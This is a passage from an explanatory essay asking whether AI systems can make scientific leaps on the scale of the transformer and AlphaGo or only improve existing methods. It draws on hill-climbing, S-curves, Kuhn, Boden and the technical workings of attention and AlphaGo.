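# Can AI systems make scientific leaps on the scale of the transformer or AlphaGo, or only improve existing methods?

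## What is the difference between improving a method and making a leap?

Most progress in science and engineering comes from improving things that already work, such as making a program run faster or an instrument measure more precisely, and leaves the field much as it was. A leap is a rarer advance that changes the field itself, so that later work builds on it. In machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which programs learn from data, the usual examples are the transformer and AlphaGo. The transformer is the design that Google researchers published in 2017 and that underlies today's language models. AlphaGo is the DeepMind program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016. People came up with the ideas behind both. AI systems now do part of the research that produces their successors, but researchers disagree about whether these systems could come up with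 comparably important ideas or can only improve the ideas people give them.

The disagreement matters because every approach eventually reaches its limit. If AI systems can only improve existing approaches, they will reach those limits faster than people could, and further progress will then depend on human ideas. That dependence may end if AI systems can make leaps. The question is practical, since *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a workshop report from Georgetown University, describes AI systems as increasingly integral to the research pipeline at leading AI companies. A newsletter essay, Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, describes two possible results of automating that pipeline: faster progress within the familiar kind of AI, which might matter less than the industry believes, or a change in the nature of AI itself.

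The distinction matters in other sciences too. In *Designing AI for Disruptive Science*, Djajadikerta warns of "hypernormal science", in which predictions keep getting better within current models while scientists lose the capacity to ask new categories of question. The essay cites a study of 41 million research papers, which found that scientists who use AI publish more and are cited more, but that AI-assisted research as a whole covers a range of topics around five percent narrower. This is suggestive but not decisive evidence of hypernormal science, since a field can narrow for a while because a new tool works best where data are plentiful.

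The systems in question are mostly language models and the research agents that people build around them. A language model is a large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. In the first stage of training, the model receives text (trillions of words of it, as Djajadikerta notes) and gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The loss for each token is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so the loss is near zero when that probability was high and large when it was very low. The training program repeatedly adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the average loss. Later stages use examples of good answers and reinforcement learning, which makes outputs more likely when a human rater or an automatic check scores them highly. A research agent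 runs such a model in a loop in which it proposes a hypothesis, writes the code, runs the experiment, reads the result and decides what to try next. Training in small steps does not by itself limit the finished model to proposing small steps, since an agent can, for example, discard a program and write a different one from scratch.

### Hill-climbing

Hill-climbing is about the simplest way to improve something automatically. The procedure changes its current solution, keeps the change if the score improves, drops it otherwise, and repeats. The score is whatever number the procedure tries to improve, such as a program's running time or a model's loss. Suppose that eight candidate designs stand in a row, and that higher scores are better:

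| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 4 | 7 | 10 | 6 | 1 | 5 | 14 | 30 |

A climber that starts at position 1 and moves one position at a time raises its score from 4 to 7 to 10, then stops at position 3 because both neighbouring positions score lower. Position 3 is a local optimum, meaning that no small change improves it although better solutions exist further away. Position 8 scores 30, three times as much, but reaching it one step at a time means passing through scores of 6, 1 and 5, and the climber doesn't take steps that lower its score. Jumping two or three positions ahead doesn't help either, because those positions score 1 and 5. A jump of four reaches a score of 14, one ordinary step from 30.

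The result depends largely on the starting point. If the climber always moves to the better neighbour, the first five positions lead to 10 and only the last three lead to 30.

Jumping looks easy with only eight positions, but in the space of all computer programs, a long random jump nearly always lands on something that does not run. A useful jump needs either a reason for its direction or a series of intermediate steps whose value the final score does not show. No jump can leave the search space, which is the set of candidates that a procedure can express and reach, so a search over eight positions never finds a ninth. Whoever sets up the search usually fixes this space in advance.

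AI researchers use the term "hill-climbing" literally. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, writes of getting its automated researchers to "hill-climb" faster on a metric. It sees the key bottleneck for its alignment research moving to the design of metrics that such systems can climb without overfitting (scoring well on the metric without getting better at the real task). *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from AI as Normal Technology, raises the question of how much frontier AI progress could come from hill-climbing on tasks with checkable answers. *Beyond hill climbing* (2026), from the investors' newsletter Air Street Press, introduces a talk by Roberta Raileanu of Google DeepMind. It argues that agents can already slightly improve the state of the art on problems such as speeding up code for a graphics chip, but that over long runs they level off where human researchers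 keep going, because they do not reliably make conceptual leaps.

### Why a better approach can look worse at first

Levelling off is not peculiar to machines. Engineers and economists often describe the performance of a technology with an S-curve: slow at first, then fast, then flat as the approach nears its limit. The usual formula is the logistic function:

$$y(t) = \frac{K}{1 + e^{-(t-a)/b}}$$

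Here *y* is performance at time *t*, *K* is the ceiling, *a* is the time of fastest growth (when performance is half the ceiling), and *b* sets how gradual the rise is. *Strategic forecasting of internet of things technologies through patent social network* (2023) fits the same formula to cumulative patent counts, partly because each parameter has a plain meaning. The curve's shape follows from its growth rate, (*y*/*b*)(1 − *y*/*K*). Growth is slow early on because there is little to build on, which keeps the first factor small, and slow again later because little room remains below the ceiling, which makes the second factor small.

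For example, an old approach might have a ceiling of 100 and grow fastest in year 4, while a new one might have a ceiling of 300 and grow fastest in year 14, with *b* equal to 2 years for both.

| Year | Old approach | New approach |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 88 | 14 |
| 10 | 95 | 36 |
| 12 | 98 | 81 |
| 14 | 99 | 150 |
| 18 | 100 | 264 |

In year 8, switching to the new approach means dropping from a score of 88 to 14. A hill-climber, which accepts only immediate improvements, would never switch. Yet the new approach catches up between years 12 and 13 and ends far ahead, so the hill-climber rejects the better technology when most of its advantage is still to come.

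The early part of the curve doesn't show where the ceiling is. Well before the midpoint, the formula is close to *K*e^((*t*−*a*)/*b*), a plain exponential in which a high ceiling with a late midpoint looks just like a low ceiling with an early one. In year 4, the new approach in the table scores 2.0, and an approach with a ceiling of only 30 and a midpoint at year 9.4 scores 1.9. Anyone choosing between them at that point has to rely on something other than the score.

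The S-curve is also more reliable for describing the past than for predicting the future. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare attribute the flattening to physical limits, such as a sailing ship's dependence on wind power, and caution that the S-curve "is not a magic forecasting tool". A technology that overtakes a rival also doesn't always stay ahead. *Demystifying Disruption*, a study of 36 technologies in seven markets, found that the performance of rival technologies crossed more than once and that many rivals continued to coexist.

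### Kuhn: normal science and revolutions

An S-curve needs an agreed measure of performance, but in science the measure itself can change, which is a large part of Thomas Kuhn's argument. Kuhn, a physicist turned historian and philosopher of science, published *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* in 1962 and gave the word "paradigm" its modern use. A paradigm is the shared framework of a field: its basic concepts, methods, and standards for a good problem and a good answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* explains that Kuhn also used the word more narrowly for an exemplary piece of work, such as Newton's *Principia*, that suggests new puzzles to later scientists and ways to solve them, and gives a standard for judging the solutions.

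Most research, on this account, is "normal science", in which researchers solve puzzles much as people solve crosswords, expecting an answer to exist and the methods for finding it to be familiar. Kuhn called the puzzles that resist solution anomalies. Scientists set the first anomalies aside or explain them away rather than abandon the paradigm. A crisis comes when especially troublesome anomalies accumulate and scientists lose confidence in the paradigm, for instance because an anomaly casts doubt on the theory behind a common instrument. A revolution occurs if a rival framework then replaces the old one.

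Nineteenth-century physicists held that light, like sound, needed a medium to travel through, which they called the ether. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley sent light along two perpendicular paths, expecting the Earth's motion through the ether to delay one beam slightly, and detected no difference. As Djajadikerta recounts, many physicists kept the ether anyway. Hendrik Lorentz proposed that objects moving through it shrink in the direction of travel by enough to cancel the effect. Albert Einstein then dropped the ether and started from two principles: the laws of physics are the same in every uniformly moving frame, and so is the speed of light in a vacuum. At first the two theories explained the known data about equally well, so a judge who scored them on those data would have had little reason to prefer Einstein's. His theory won out over time because it led to so much else,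 including the equivalence of mass and energy.

Mabrok (2026), in *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge*, joins this history to the picture of the climber. Each scientific framework *f* has an "explanatory cost" *C*(*f*), which rises with the phenomena it fails to explain, the labour of extracting predictions from it, and its conceptual obscurity. Science moves by small steps downhill:

$$f_{t+1} = f_t - \eta \nabla C(f_t)$$

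where η is the speed at which the scientific community absorbs changes and ∇*C* is the local slope. (Low cost is good here, so the valleys play the part of the peaks.) Mabrok's thesis is that science now sits where the slope is close to zero although better frameworks exist elsewhere, and that Kuhn's paradigm shifts resemble large random jumps.

This metaphor is helpful but incomplete as mathematics, because nobody can compute *C*, and Kuhn gave a reason to doubt that a single fixed *C* exists. Many people in the seventeenth century faulted Newton's theory of gravity because it involved action at a distance with no underlying mechanism. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, once Newton's theory had become the model for others, a missing mechanism no longer counted as an objection, and people even counted the similarity to Newton's equation in favour of Coulomb's law of electric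 attraction. The scores in the row of eight positions stay fixed as the climber moves, but a scientific revolution can change some of them. A system that optimises a fixed score may therefore miss a new framework even if it can jump any distance.

The standard objection to Kuhn is that he draws the contrast too sharply. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin argued in 1970 that revisions to a field's ideas are much more common and less dramatic than Kuhn supposed, and that they happen in ordinary science too. Kuhn could reply that these revisions change only the puzzle-solutions, not the paradigm. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this reply requires a clear distinction between the paradigm and everything else, which Kuhn arguably never supplied in detail. If Toulmin is right, leaps come in all sizes, and the question is how large a leap AI can make.

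"Normal" scientific work matters too. An essay from the technical publisher O'Reilly points out that thousands of later scientists fitted together the pieces of the quantum mechanics revolution. It also questions whether anyone would care about Einstein without Arthur Eddington's measurements during the 1919 solar eclipse.

### Boden: three kinds of creativity

While Kuhn described communities, Margaret Boden, a cognitive scientist who wrote about AI for decades, asked how a single mind or program produces a new idea. In *Computer Models of Creativity* (2009), she distinguishes ideas new to the person who has them from ideas nobody has had before, and describes three ways of arriving at either.

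Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as when William Harvey described the heart as a pump. Exploratory creativity works inside a "conceptual space", a style of thinking with its own mostly unspoken rules, and finds new ideas that those rules allow. Transformational creativity changes one of the rules, which makes previously impossible ideas possible. Boden's example is benzene. Chemists assumed that organic molecules were strings of carbon atoms, so they could not arrive at a ring by exploring within that assumption. Friedrich von Kekulé dropped the requirement that the string have open ends. This made aromatic chemistry possible, and chemists then explored it for many years.

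Boden classes the vast majority of what even the most original scientists and artists do as exploration, although transformation is more celebrated. In the same 2009 article, she judges combination the hardest of the three for a computer, because no program at the time had anything like an adult's stock of concepts and associations. Language models have since acquired a very large stock.

The best-known objection is that transformation is only exploration of a larger space. *A preliminary framework for description, analysis and comparison of creative systems* (Wiggins, 2006) formalizes this objection. It starts with a universe *U* of all possible concepts. A set of rules *R* defines which concepts belong to the current conceptual space *C*. A second set, *T*, describes how a particular creator moves between concepts, and a third, *E*, determines which of the concepts found are valuable. *R*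 and *T* are themselves strings in some language, and a program can search through strings. Changing the rules is then a search one level up, where the candidates are rule sets.

Boden replies that exploration still differs from transformation because exploration keeps the initial rules of the space, while transformation changes some of them. She concedes that the line is not clear-cut. Even a trivial rule change makes something possible that was impossible before, so someone still has to judge whether a change is superficial or fundamental.

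The concession seems right, and it makes the AI question less mysterious. If Wiggins is correct, a machine can in principle transform a space, provided that somebody or something gives it a language for writing new rules. The difficulty is then the amount of search required. In Wiggins's scheme, a new rule set is valuable if it allows at least one new concept that is valuable under *E*, and the searcher has to explore the new space to find out whether it does. Each step in the search for rule sets may therefore require a whole search for concepts.

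### A solution, a method, a framework

People arguing about whether an AI system has made a leap often confuse three achievements: a surprising solution to a set problem, a new method, and a new framework. A 2017 chess game between DeepMind's program AlphaZero and the chess engine Stockfish gives examples of the first two. AlphaZero made a bishop move that looked poor by the usual rules of thumb but turned out, much later in the game, to be strong. The move was a surprising solution to a problem set from outside (win this game), with a test of success that also came from outside. AlphaZero's way of learning was a new method. It started from the rules alone and played millions of games against itself, whereas Stockfish relied on deep search and on evaluation rules that people had designed. The aim was still to win at chess. AlphaZero found the move, but people devised its training, so the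 move doesn't show that the program invented a new way of doing AI.

A new framework changes which questions people ask. In the mid-nineteenth century, William Farr mapped cholera deaths in London and found that they fell steeply with height above the Thames. He thought noxious vapours gathered in low places, but in fact low-lying districts were closer to contaminated river water. Djajadikerta argues that an AI trained on Farr's records could have predicted very well which neighbourhoods the next outbreak would hit hardest, but would not have discovered a waterborne microbe, because no column in the records represented one. Besides improving the prediction of cholera deaths, germ theory gave medicine new things to look for, which led to antibiotics and antiseptic surgery.

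Wiggins's symbols sort these cases fairly well. A concept may lie inside the space *C* and within reach of the existing technique *T*, but be very hard to get to. It may lie inside *C* but beyond the reach of *T*, so the creator has to change *T*. Or it may lie outside *C*, so that only a change to *R*, the rules that the whole field shares, lets it in. The fit is imperfect because for Wiggins *T* belongs to an individual, while a new method in science usually spreads to everyone. The framework also leaves open how a discovery might change *E*, the standard of value, which is the part of a revolution that Kuhn cared about most. *R* can change while *E* stays the same. With benzene, Kekulé changed the rules about molecules, but chemists went on judging theories by whether they explained the chemical data.

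Surprise is a bad way to tell a leap from an improvement. Wiggins treats it as an emotion in the audience, not a property of whatever made the discovery, and people can be astonished by a chess move but unmoved by a new framework that has not yet produced anything. A change of framework is also not always more valuable than a solution within the old one. A change to *R* might admit only one new concept, of little interest, while a find deep inside the old space might be worth more than many such changes.

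Work that begins as ordinary science can also turn out to be a leap. Biologists could pose and investigate the question of DNA's structure within ordinary science. No crisis preceded the answer, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the case as evidence against Kuhn's view that revolutions come only from anomalies. But the double helix immediately suggested how a cell might copy its genetic information, and biologists spent the following decades on questions it opened up.

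## Were the transformer and AlphaGo really leaps?

Like the double helix, the transformer and AlphaGo solved problems that researchers were already working on. The transformer's inventors wanted to translate text better with less training, and they tested it on standard translation tasks. AlphaGo's inventors wanted a program that could beat professional Go players, a goal AI researchers had pursued for decades. Both teams cited the work they built on, so readers can check how much of each invention was new.

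### What the transformer's inventors borrowed

By 2017 the leading translation programs had two parts: an encoder, which turns the original sentence into vectors (lists of numbers), and a decoder, which produces the translation one token at a time. Both were usually recurrent neural networks, or RNNs. An RNN goes through a text in order. At each position *t* it computes a vector called the hidden state from the current token *x* and the previous hidden state:

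$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t)$$

RNNs tend to lose information from early words because it has to be preserved through every later update. In 2014 Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio eased this problem with attention, which lets the decoder draw directly on the words of the original sentence that are most relevant to the next word of the translation. Attention spread quickly, but researchers nearly always combined it with an RNN.

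Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, kept the attention and removed the RNN. Most of the other parts came from earlier work that they cite:

| Part | Date of earlier work | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder and decoder | 2014 | Splits translation into representing one text and producing another |
| Attention | 2014 | Connects the decoder to the original sentence |
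| Self-attention | 2016 | Connects the words of a single text to each other |
| Residual connections | 2016 | Add a layer's input to its output, which makes deep networks easier to train |
| Layer normalisation | 2016 | Keeps the numbers inside the network in a steady range |
| Position vectors | 2017 | Tell the network where in the text each token stands |

Even attention without recurrence had a precedent. Jakob Uszkoreit, who proposed the transformer's central idea, had co-written a 2016 paper on a model that used it for a different language task.

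The aim of avoiding step-by-step computation wasn't new either. ByteNet and ConvS2S had replaced recurrence with convolution, in which each layer combines neighbouring positions and can process all positions at once. But in these systems, connecting two words takes more operations the further apart they are, which makes long-range relationships harder to learn. A single self-attention layer connects any two words directly.

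Vaswani and colleagues claimed to have built the first model that turns one sequence into another using self-attention alone, without recurrence or convolution. Noam Shazeer contributed smaller inventions that made this work, including multi-head attention, which runs several attention calculations side by side.

### How attention works

The central formula is short:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

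The model multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It compares one token's query with another token's key to determine how much weight to give the second token's value when updating the first. *Q*, *K* and *V* hold the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, one per row, and *d*ₖ is the number of entries in each key.

*Transformer* (Uszkoreit, 2017), a post on Google's research blog, gives the example "I arrived at the bank after crossing the river", in which the last word shows which kind of bank is meant. A simplified version uses three of those tokens and invented numbers, with *d*ₖ = 4 and a query of (1, 1, 1, 1) for "bank". The two numbers in each value stand for "water" and "money", although the numbers in a real model have no such labels.

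| Token | Key | Query · key | Divided by √4 | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bank | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0.24 | (5, 5) |
| crossing | (1, −1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | (2, 2) |
| river | (2, 1, 1, 0) | 4 | 2 | 0.67 | (10, 0) |

The softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. It raises *e* to the power of each score, which gives 2.72, 1 and 7.39, and divides each result by their sum, 11.11. The output for "bank" is the weighted average of the three values, about (8.1, 1.4). The vector for "bank" started out evenly balanced between water and money and now leans heavily towards water.

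Dividing by √*d*ₖ keeps the scores from getting too large. Without it, the scores in the example would be 2, 0 and 4, and "river" would get 87 percent of the weight. Real keys are longer (64 numbers in the original model), so undivided scores can be much larger. Softmax then gives nearly all the weight to one token, and small changes to the model's parameters barely affect the output, which slows learning.

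"Crossing" and "river" get new vectors in the same way, each with its own query. None of these calculations depends on the result of another, so a graphics chip can do them all at once as a single matrix multiplication. The tutorial *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that an RNN must compute each hidden state from the previous one, so its training time grows in proportion to the length of the text, however many processors are available.

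The decoder can train in parallel too, because the correct translation is already known during training. A mask sets the score of every later token to minus infinity, which makes its weight zero, so each prediction depends only on the tokens before it. When the trained model translates a new sentence, it still has to produce one token at a time.

The drawback of self-attention is that it has to compare every token with every other. For a text of *n* tokens and vectors of length *d*, a self-attention layer takes on the order of *n*²*d* operations and a recurrent layer *nd*². With *d* = 512, a sentence of 50 tokens takes about 1.3 million operations with self-attention and 13 million with recurrence, so self-attention was well suited to translating single sentences. For a text of 5,000 tokens, however, it takes about ten times as many operations as recurrence.

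### What the transformer achieved in 2017

The usual measure of translation quality was BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a program's output matches human translations. Vaswani and colleagues compared their models with the best published ones on translation from English. Each ensemble in the table below combines the predictions of several models.

| Model | German BLEU | French BLEU | Operations to train for German |
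|---|---|---|---|
| GNMT + RL | 24.6 | 39.92 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |
| ConvS2S | 25.16 | 40.46 | 9.6 × 10¹⁸ |
| Mixture of experts | 26.03 | 40.56 | 2.0 × 10¹⁹ |
| ConvS2S ensemble | 26.36 | 41.29 | 7.7 × 10¹⁹ |
| Transformer (base) | 27.3 | 38.1 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| Transformer (big) | 28.4 | 41.8 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |

The transformer's results on German are more impressive than its results on French. On German, the base model trained for 12 hours on a single machine with eight graphics chips and beat every earlier system, using about a third of the computation of the least demanding rival in the table. The big model trained for three and a half days and scored another point higher, but it used as much computation as GNMT, Google's previous system. On French, the base model did worse than all its rivals. "Attention Is All You Need" gives two French scores for the big model, 41.8 in the abstract and the results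 table and 41.0 in the text, and the lower score would put it behind the best ensemble.

The inventors expected the design to be useful beyond translation. They had already tried it on parsing, the analysis of a sentence's grammatical structure, where it did better than most specialised systems with little adjustment. They planned to apply it to images, audio and video, and to restrict attention to nearby positions so that it could handle very long inputs. Uszkoreit wrote in a post in August 2017 that work on images and video had begun. The transformer later became famous as a way to train one very large model to predict general text and then use it for almost any language task, but neither text proposes this. Their largest model had 213 million weights. Vaswani and colleagues found that larger versions scored better, but they gave this result half a sentence and described it as expected.

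### How AlphaGo works

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, estimate that a position has about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves. That allows roughly 250¹⁵⁰, or 10³⁶⁰, possible sequences, so a program can examine only a tiny fraction of them. It has to concentrate on promising moves and judge a position without playing out everything that could follow.

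The DeepMind team first trained a "policy network" to predict which move a strong human player would choose. It learned from 30 million positions in games on an online Go server, and it predicted the human move correctly 57 percent of the time, compared with 44 percent for the best earlier program. Researchers had been training programs to predict expert moves since at least 2006. Two groups had already used convolutional networks for it, a type of network that had done very well at recognising images. (A Go board is easy to treat as an image of 19 × 19 pixels.)

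The team then improved a copy of this network through self-play, in games against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. After each game the training program adjusted the network's weights ρ as follows:

$$\Delta\rho \propto \frac{\partial \log p_\rho(a_t \mid s_t)}{\partial \rho}\, z_t$$

Here *p* is the probability the network gave to the move *a* that it played in position *s*, and *z* is +1 if the side that played it won and −1 if that side lost. Training makes every move in a won game slightly more likely and every move in a lost game slightly less likely. Some good moves in lost games are therefore treated as bad ones, but this mostly averages out over many games. The learning rule dates from 1992, and earlier programs had learned backgammon, chess and Go through self-play. After this training, the network beat its original version in more than 80 percent of games.

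The third component, the "value network", estimates who will win from a given position. The first attempt to train one failed because positions from the same game are nearly identical and share a result, so the network memorised games. Its error was 0.19 on the games it had trained on and 0.37 on new ones. The team fixed this by generating 30 million positions, each from a different game of self-play, which brought the error to 0.226 on training positions and 0.234 on new ones. Earlier Go programs had also learned to evaluate positions, but they played at a weak amateur level, and many researchers thought it was infeasible to evaluate Go positions well.

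AlphaGo combines the networks in Monte Carlo tree search, a method that Rémi Coulom introduced for Go in 2006. The program builds a tree of possible continuations by repeating four steps many times:

1. Starting from the current position, it follows the most promising moves down the tree until it reaches a position that it has not examined yet.
2. It adds that position to the tree, and the policy network gives each legal move there a starting probability.
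3. It evaluates the position in two ways, with the value network and by playing a quick game to the end with a much faster, weaker move predictor. It averages the two results.
4. It passes the average back up the tree and updates the record of every move that led there.

In the first step, "most promising" means the move *a* with the highest value of

$$Q(a) + c\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(b)}}{1 + N(a)}$$

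where *Q* is the average result of the move so far, *P* is its starting probability, *N* is the number of times the search has tried it, and *c* is a constant. The sum counts the trials of all the moves available in that position. At first the search favours moves that a human expert would probably play. As it tries a move more often, the second term shrinks and the actual results count for more. After the last repetition, AlphaGo plays the move that it has tried most often.

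This combination also had precursors. In 2007, Coulom used a move predictor to guide tree search, and Sylvain Gelly and David Silver, later AlphaGo's lead author, added a learned evaluation. These programs used simple formulas over features of the board, while AlphaGo used deep networks, which were far slower but much more accurate. Its policy network took 3 milliseconds to choose a move, 1,500 times as long as the quick predictor.

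AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other programs. In October 2015 it beat the European champion, Fan Hui, five games to none, and in March 2016 a version with larger networks beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, four games to one.

### What AlphaGo Zero removed

In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues then removed much of what people had put into the system. AlphaGo Zero didn't learn from human games, use hand-designed features of the board, or play quick games to the end to evaluate positions. A single network, starting from random weights, produced both the move probabilities *p* and the estimate of the winner *v*.

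The new training method used the search as a teacher. The tree search usually finds better moves than the network alone, so the training program adjusts the network to match the search's move probabilities π and the actual winner *z*:

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \pi^T \log p + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term penalises wrong predictions of the winner, the second penalises differences from the search, and the third keeps the weights θ small. The improved network then makes the search stronger, which provides better targets for the next round. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to none. It used 4 of Google's specialised AI chips, while the earlier version used 48.

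During training, AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many standard sequences of moves and came to prefer some that players had not known. This is good evidence that a program doesn't need human examples to get beyond human ideas about a game. But people still supplied the rules, which it needed to play the games it learned from, as well as the scoring, the symmetries of the board and the learning method. They also took the network's design from image recognition.

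### Move 37

The best-known example of machine creativity comes from AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol. AlphaGo placed its 37th move on the fifth line from the edge, in a largely empty part of the board. According to IT Brew's *Where does AlphaGo go now* (2025), the program estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play there. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, recalls in *From games to biology and beyond* (2026) that professional commentators at first thought the move was a mistake, but about a hundred moves later the stone turned out to be in exactly the right place. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo*, Lee had thought of the program as a machine that calculates probabilities, but changed his mind when he saw the move and said, "Surely, AlphaGo is creative."

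The search formula lets a program that learned from human games choose a move that humans almost never make. The tree includes every legal move, however unlikely. An untried move with a starting probability of 0.0001 gets a bonus of only 0.001*c* after 100 trials of other moves, but 0.1*c* after a million. So the search can eventually try the move, and it will keep returning to that move if the results are good.

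Move 37 was a surprising solution to a problem that was already defined, like AlphaZero's bishop move. Air Street Press's account of Raileanu's talk describes Go as a closed world in which a move wins or doesn't, whereas much of the work in science is deciding what counts as progress. Hassabis similarly thinks true invention would mean creating a game as deep and elegant as Go, which is harder than finding a new strategy for it.

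A Go player might reasonably object that this understates the importance of move 37. Google DeepMind says the move overturned centuries of received wisdom, and players of all levels have studied it since. If people now judge positions differently because of AlphaGo, the program has changed part of the framework of Go, roughly as a scientific discovery changes a field's idea of a good answer. But this change was accidental, and people drew the general lesson from the move. Surprise alone is also weak evidence of a leap, since Lee Sedol's winning move 78 in the fourth game was just as improbable by the same 1-in-10,000 measure.

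AlphaGo itself is a better comparison for the transformer than move 37, because the system's inventors had to decide how a machine should learn Go. Move 37 shows what a search can find once somebody has built it, though people often discuss the move and the system as if they were the same achievement.

### Recombination or leap?

The case that both inventions were recombinations is strong. Almost every part existed already, and the inventors had helped to create several of them. Uszkoreit had worked on an earlier attention model, and Shazeer had co-written the paper on a mixture-of-experts model, one of the transformer's rivals. Nal Kalchbrenner led the work on ByteNet, co-wrote the AlphaGo paper and gave the transformer team comments on theirs. Both the transformer and AlphaGo Zero also borrowed from work on other problems, using residual connections that researchers had developed for recognising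 images.

Raileanu treats this as typical of innovation. She quotes Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman's claim that nobody invented the prerequisites of a major invention with that invention in mind. Her example is the vacuum tube, which engineers developed to amplify radio signals and which later made electronic computers possible. In Boden's terms, the transformer and AlphaGo would then count mainly as combinational creativity.

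Other groups were also close to developing similar systems. By 2017 several teams were building translation models that processed all positions in parallel, and by 2015 two groups had published convolutional networks for Go. If the transformer and AlphaGo teams had stopped, others might well have built something similar within a few years, although there is no way to check.

The opposing case is that the list of parts looks obvious only because everyone now knows which ones to include. If a researcher in 2016 had 20 promising components, each of which could be included or left out, there would be more than a million combinations. Testing them all on the transformer team's machine, at 12 hours each, would take over 1,400 years. Most researchers had access to the same published ideas, and many spent those years improving recurrent networks. *Deep Learning for Physicists* describes the transformer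 as the result of the simple question of whether the recurrent network was necessary at all. That question was harder to act on than to understand, because it meant discarding the central part of the best systems available.

According to the paper's notes on who did what, Uszkoreit proposed replacing RNNs with self-attention and started the effort to test the idea. Ashish Vaswani and Illia Polosukhin built the first models. Niki Parmar then tuned and evaluated "countless model variants", while Łukasz Kaiser and Aidan Gomez replaced the team's software, which greatly sped up the research. So the team made one large change and then improved on it in many small steps.

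AlphaGo provides clearer evidence that a better approach can look worse at first. The strongest earlier program that relied only on a convolutional network, built by four people who later worked on AlphaGo, won 11 percent of its games against Pachi, a leading program based on tree search. Anyone choosing by score alone would have stayed with tree search and its hand-designed rules. After self-play, AlphaGo's policy network won 85 percent of its games against Pachi without any search. It also wasn't obvious which network should guide AlphaGo's search. The self-play network was the stronger player, but AlphaGo did better with the earlier network trained to imitate human moves, presumably because people consider a wider range of good moves.

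For the transformer, the initial dip in performance may have been shallow or absent. With one attention head instead of eight, the base model lost only 0.9 BLEU points on English-to-German translation. Subtracting that from its final score gives about 26.4, roughly level with the best earlier ensemble. The loss and the final score were measured on slightly different tests, so this comparison is rough, but it suggests that the idea was competitive before the team had perfected it. A search procedure that could replace the recurrent network with self-attention might have reached an encouraging score fairly soon.

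The two readings are compatible, since one describes what the inventions consist of and the other explains why they were hard to find. Neither invention changed its field's framework immediately. The transformer was a new method for an existing task, judged by an existing metric, and it became a leap when later researchers started from it instead of from recurrent networks. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, names it in *Automating AI Research* as an example of the "paradigm-shifting" ideas that people occasionally produce. The case for calling AlphaGo a leap is somewhat weaker. Its combination of learning and search led directly to AlphaZero and to AlphaProof, which proves mathematical statements, but it works best where a program can simulate the consequences of its choices and check the result.

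Both inventions also had a test that everyone already accepted. A BLEU score or a won game showed within days whether the new approach worked. By contrast, the existing data hardly distinguished Einstein's theory from Lorentz's. Leaps like the transformer and AlphaGo should therefore be easier for an AI system to make than leaps like relativity, if it can propose the right change and has the computing power to test it.

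The version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui ran on 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 graphics chips. The transformer needed only eight graphics chips, but it also depended on hardware, because its main advantage, parallel training, would have helped little on a machine that did one calculation at a time.

People recognized the importance of AlphaGo and the transformer partly at once and partly much later. AlphaGo's defeat of Lee Sedol was front-page news, but a win at Go could not show how widely its methods would apply. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) introduced the transformer, and its clearest measured gain was two points on German translation in BLEU, a measure of translation quality. One of its reviewers at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, called the approach "quite strikingly different" and saw that it could replace RNNs entirely, but only for turning one sequence into another.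 By March 2024, when NVIDIA brought seven of the paper's eight authors together on stage, other papers had cited it more than 100,000 times.

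## Why might a language model be unable to leave the ideas it was trained on?

A language model learns by predicting what people have written, so it is reasonable to suspect that one trained on the translation research of 2016 would have kept improving recurrent networks instead of proposing to drop them, as Uszkoreit did. Several researchers have tried to justify this suspicion, but they disagree about whether the problem is how models reason, how companies train them, or how little a model can learn from prediction.

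### Deduction, induction and abduction

Tom Zahavy, a Google DeepMind researcher who worked on AlphaProof, thinks the problem is reasoning. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) uses a scheme from the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce in which every inference connects a rule, a case and a result. For example, the rule might be that rain wets the street, the case that it rained last night, and the result that the street is wet.

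| Inference | Starts from | Arrives at | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | Rule and case | Result | Rain wets the street and it rained, so the street is wet |
| Induction | Cases and results | Rule | The street was wet after every rainy night, so rain wets the street |
| Abduction | Rule and result | Case | Rain wets the street and the street is wet, so it probably rained |

Only deduction guarantees its conclusion. A wet street suggests that it rained, but someone might have washed the street. Zahavy compares deduction to running a program, and induction to writing a function that passes a set of tests. He thinks language models are good at induction and are quickly mastering deduction, but lack abduction.

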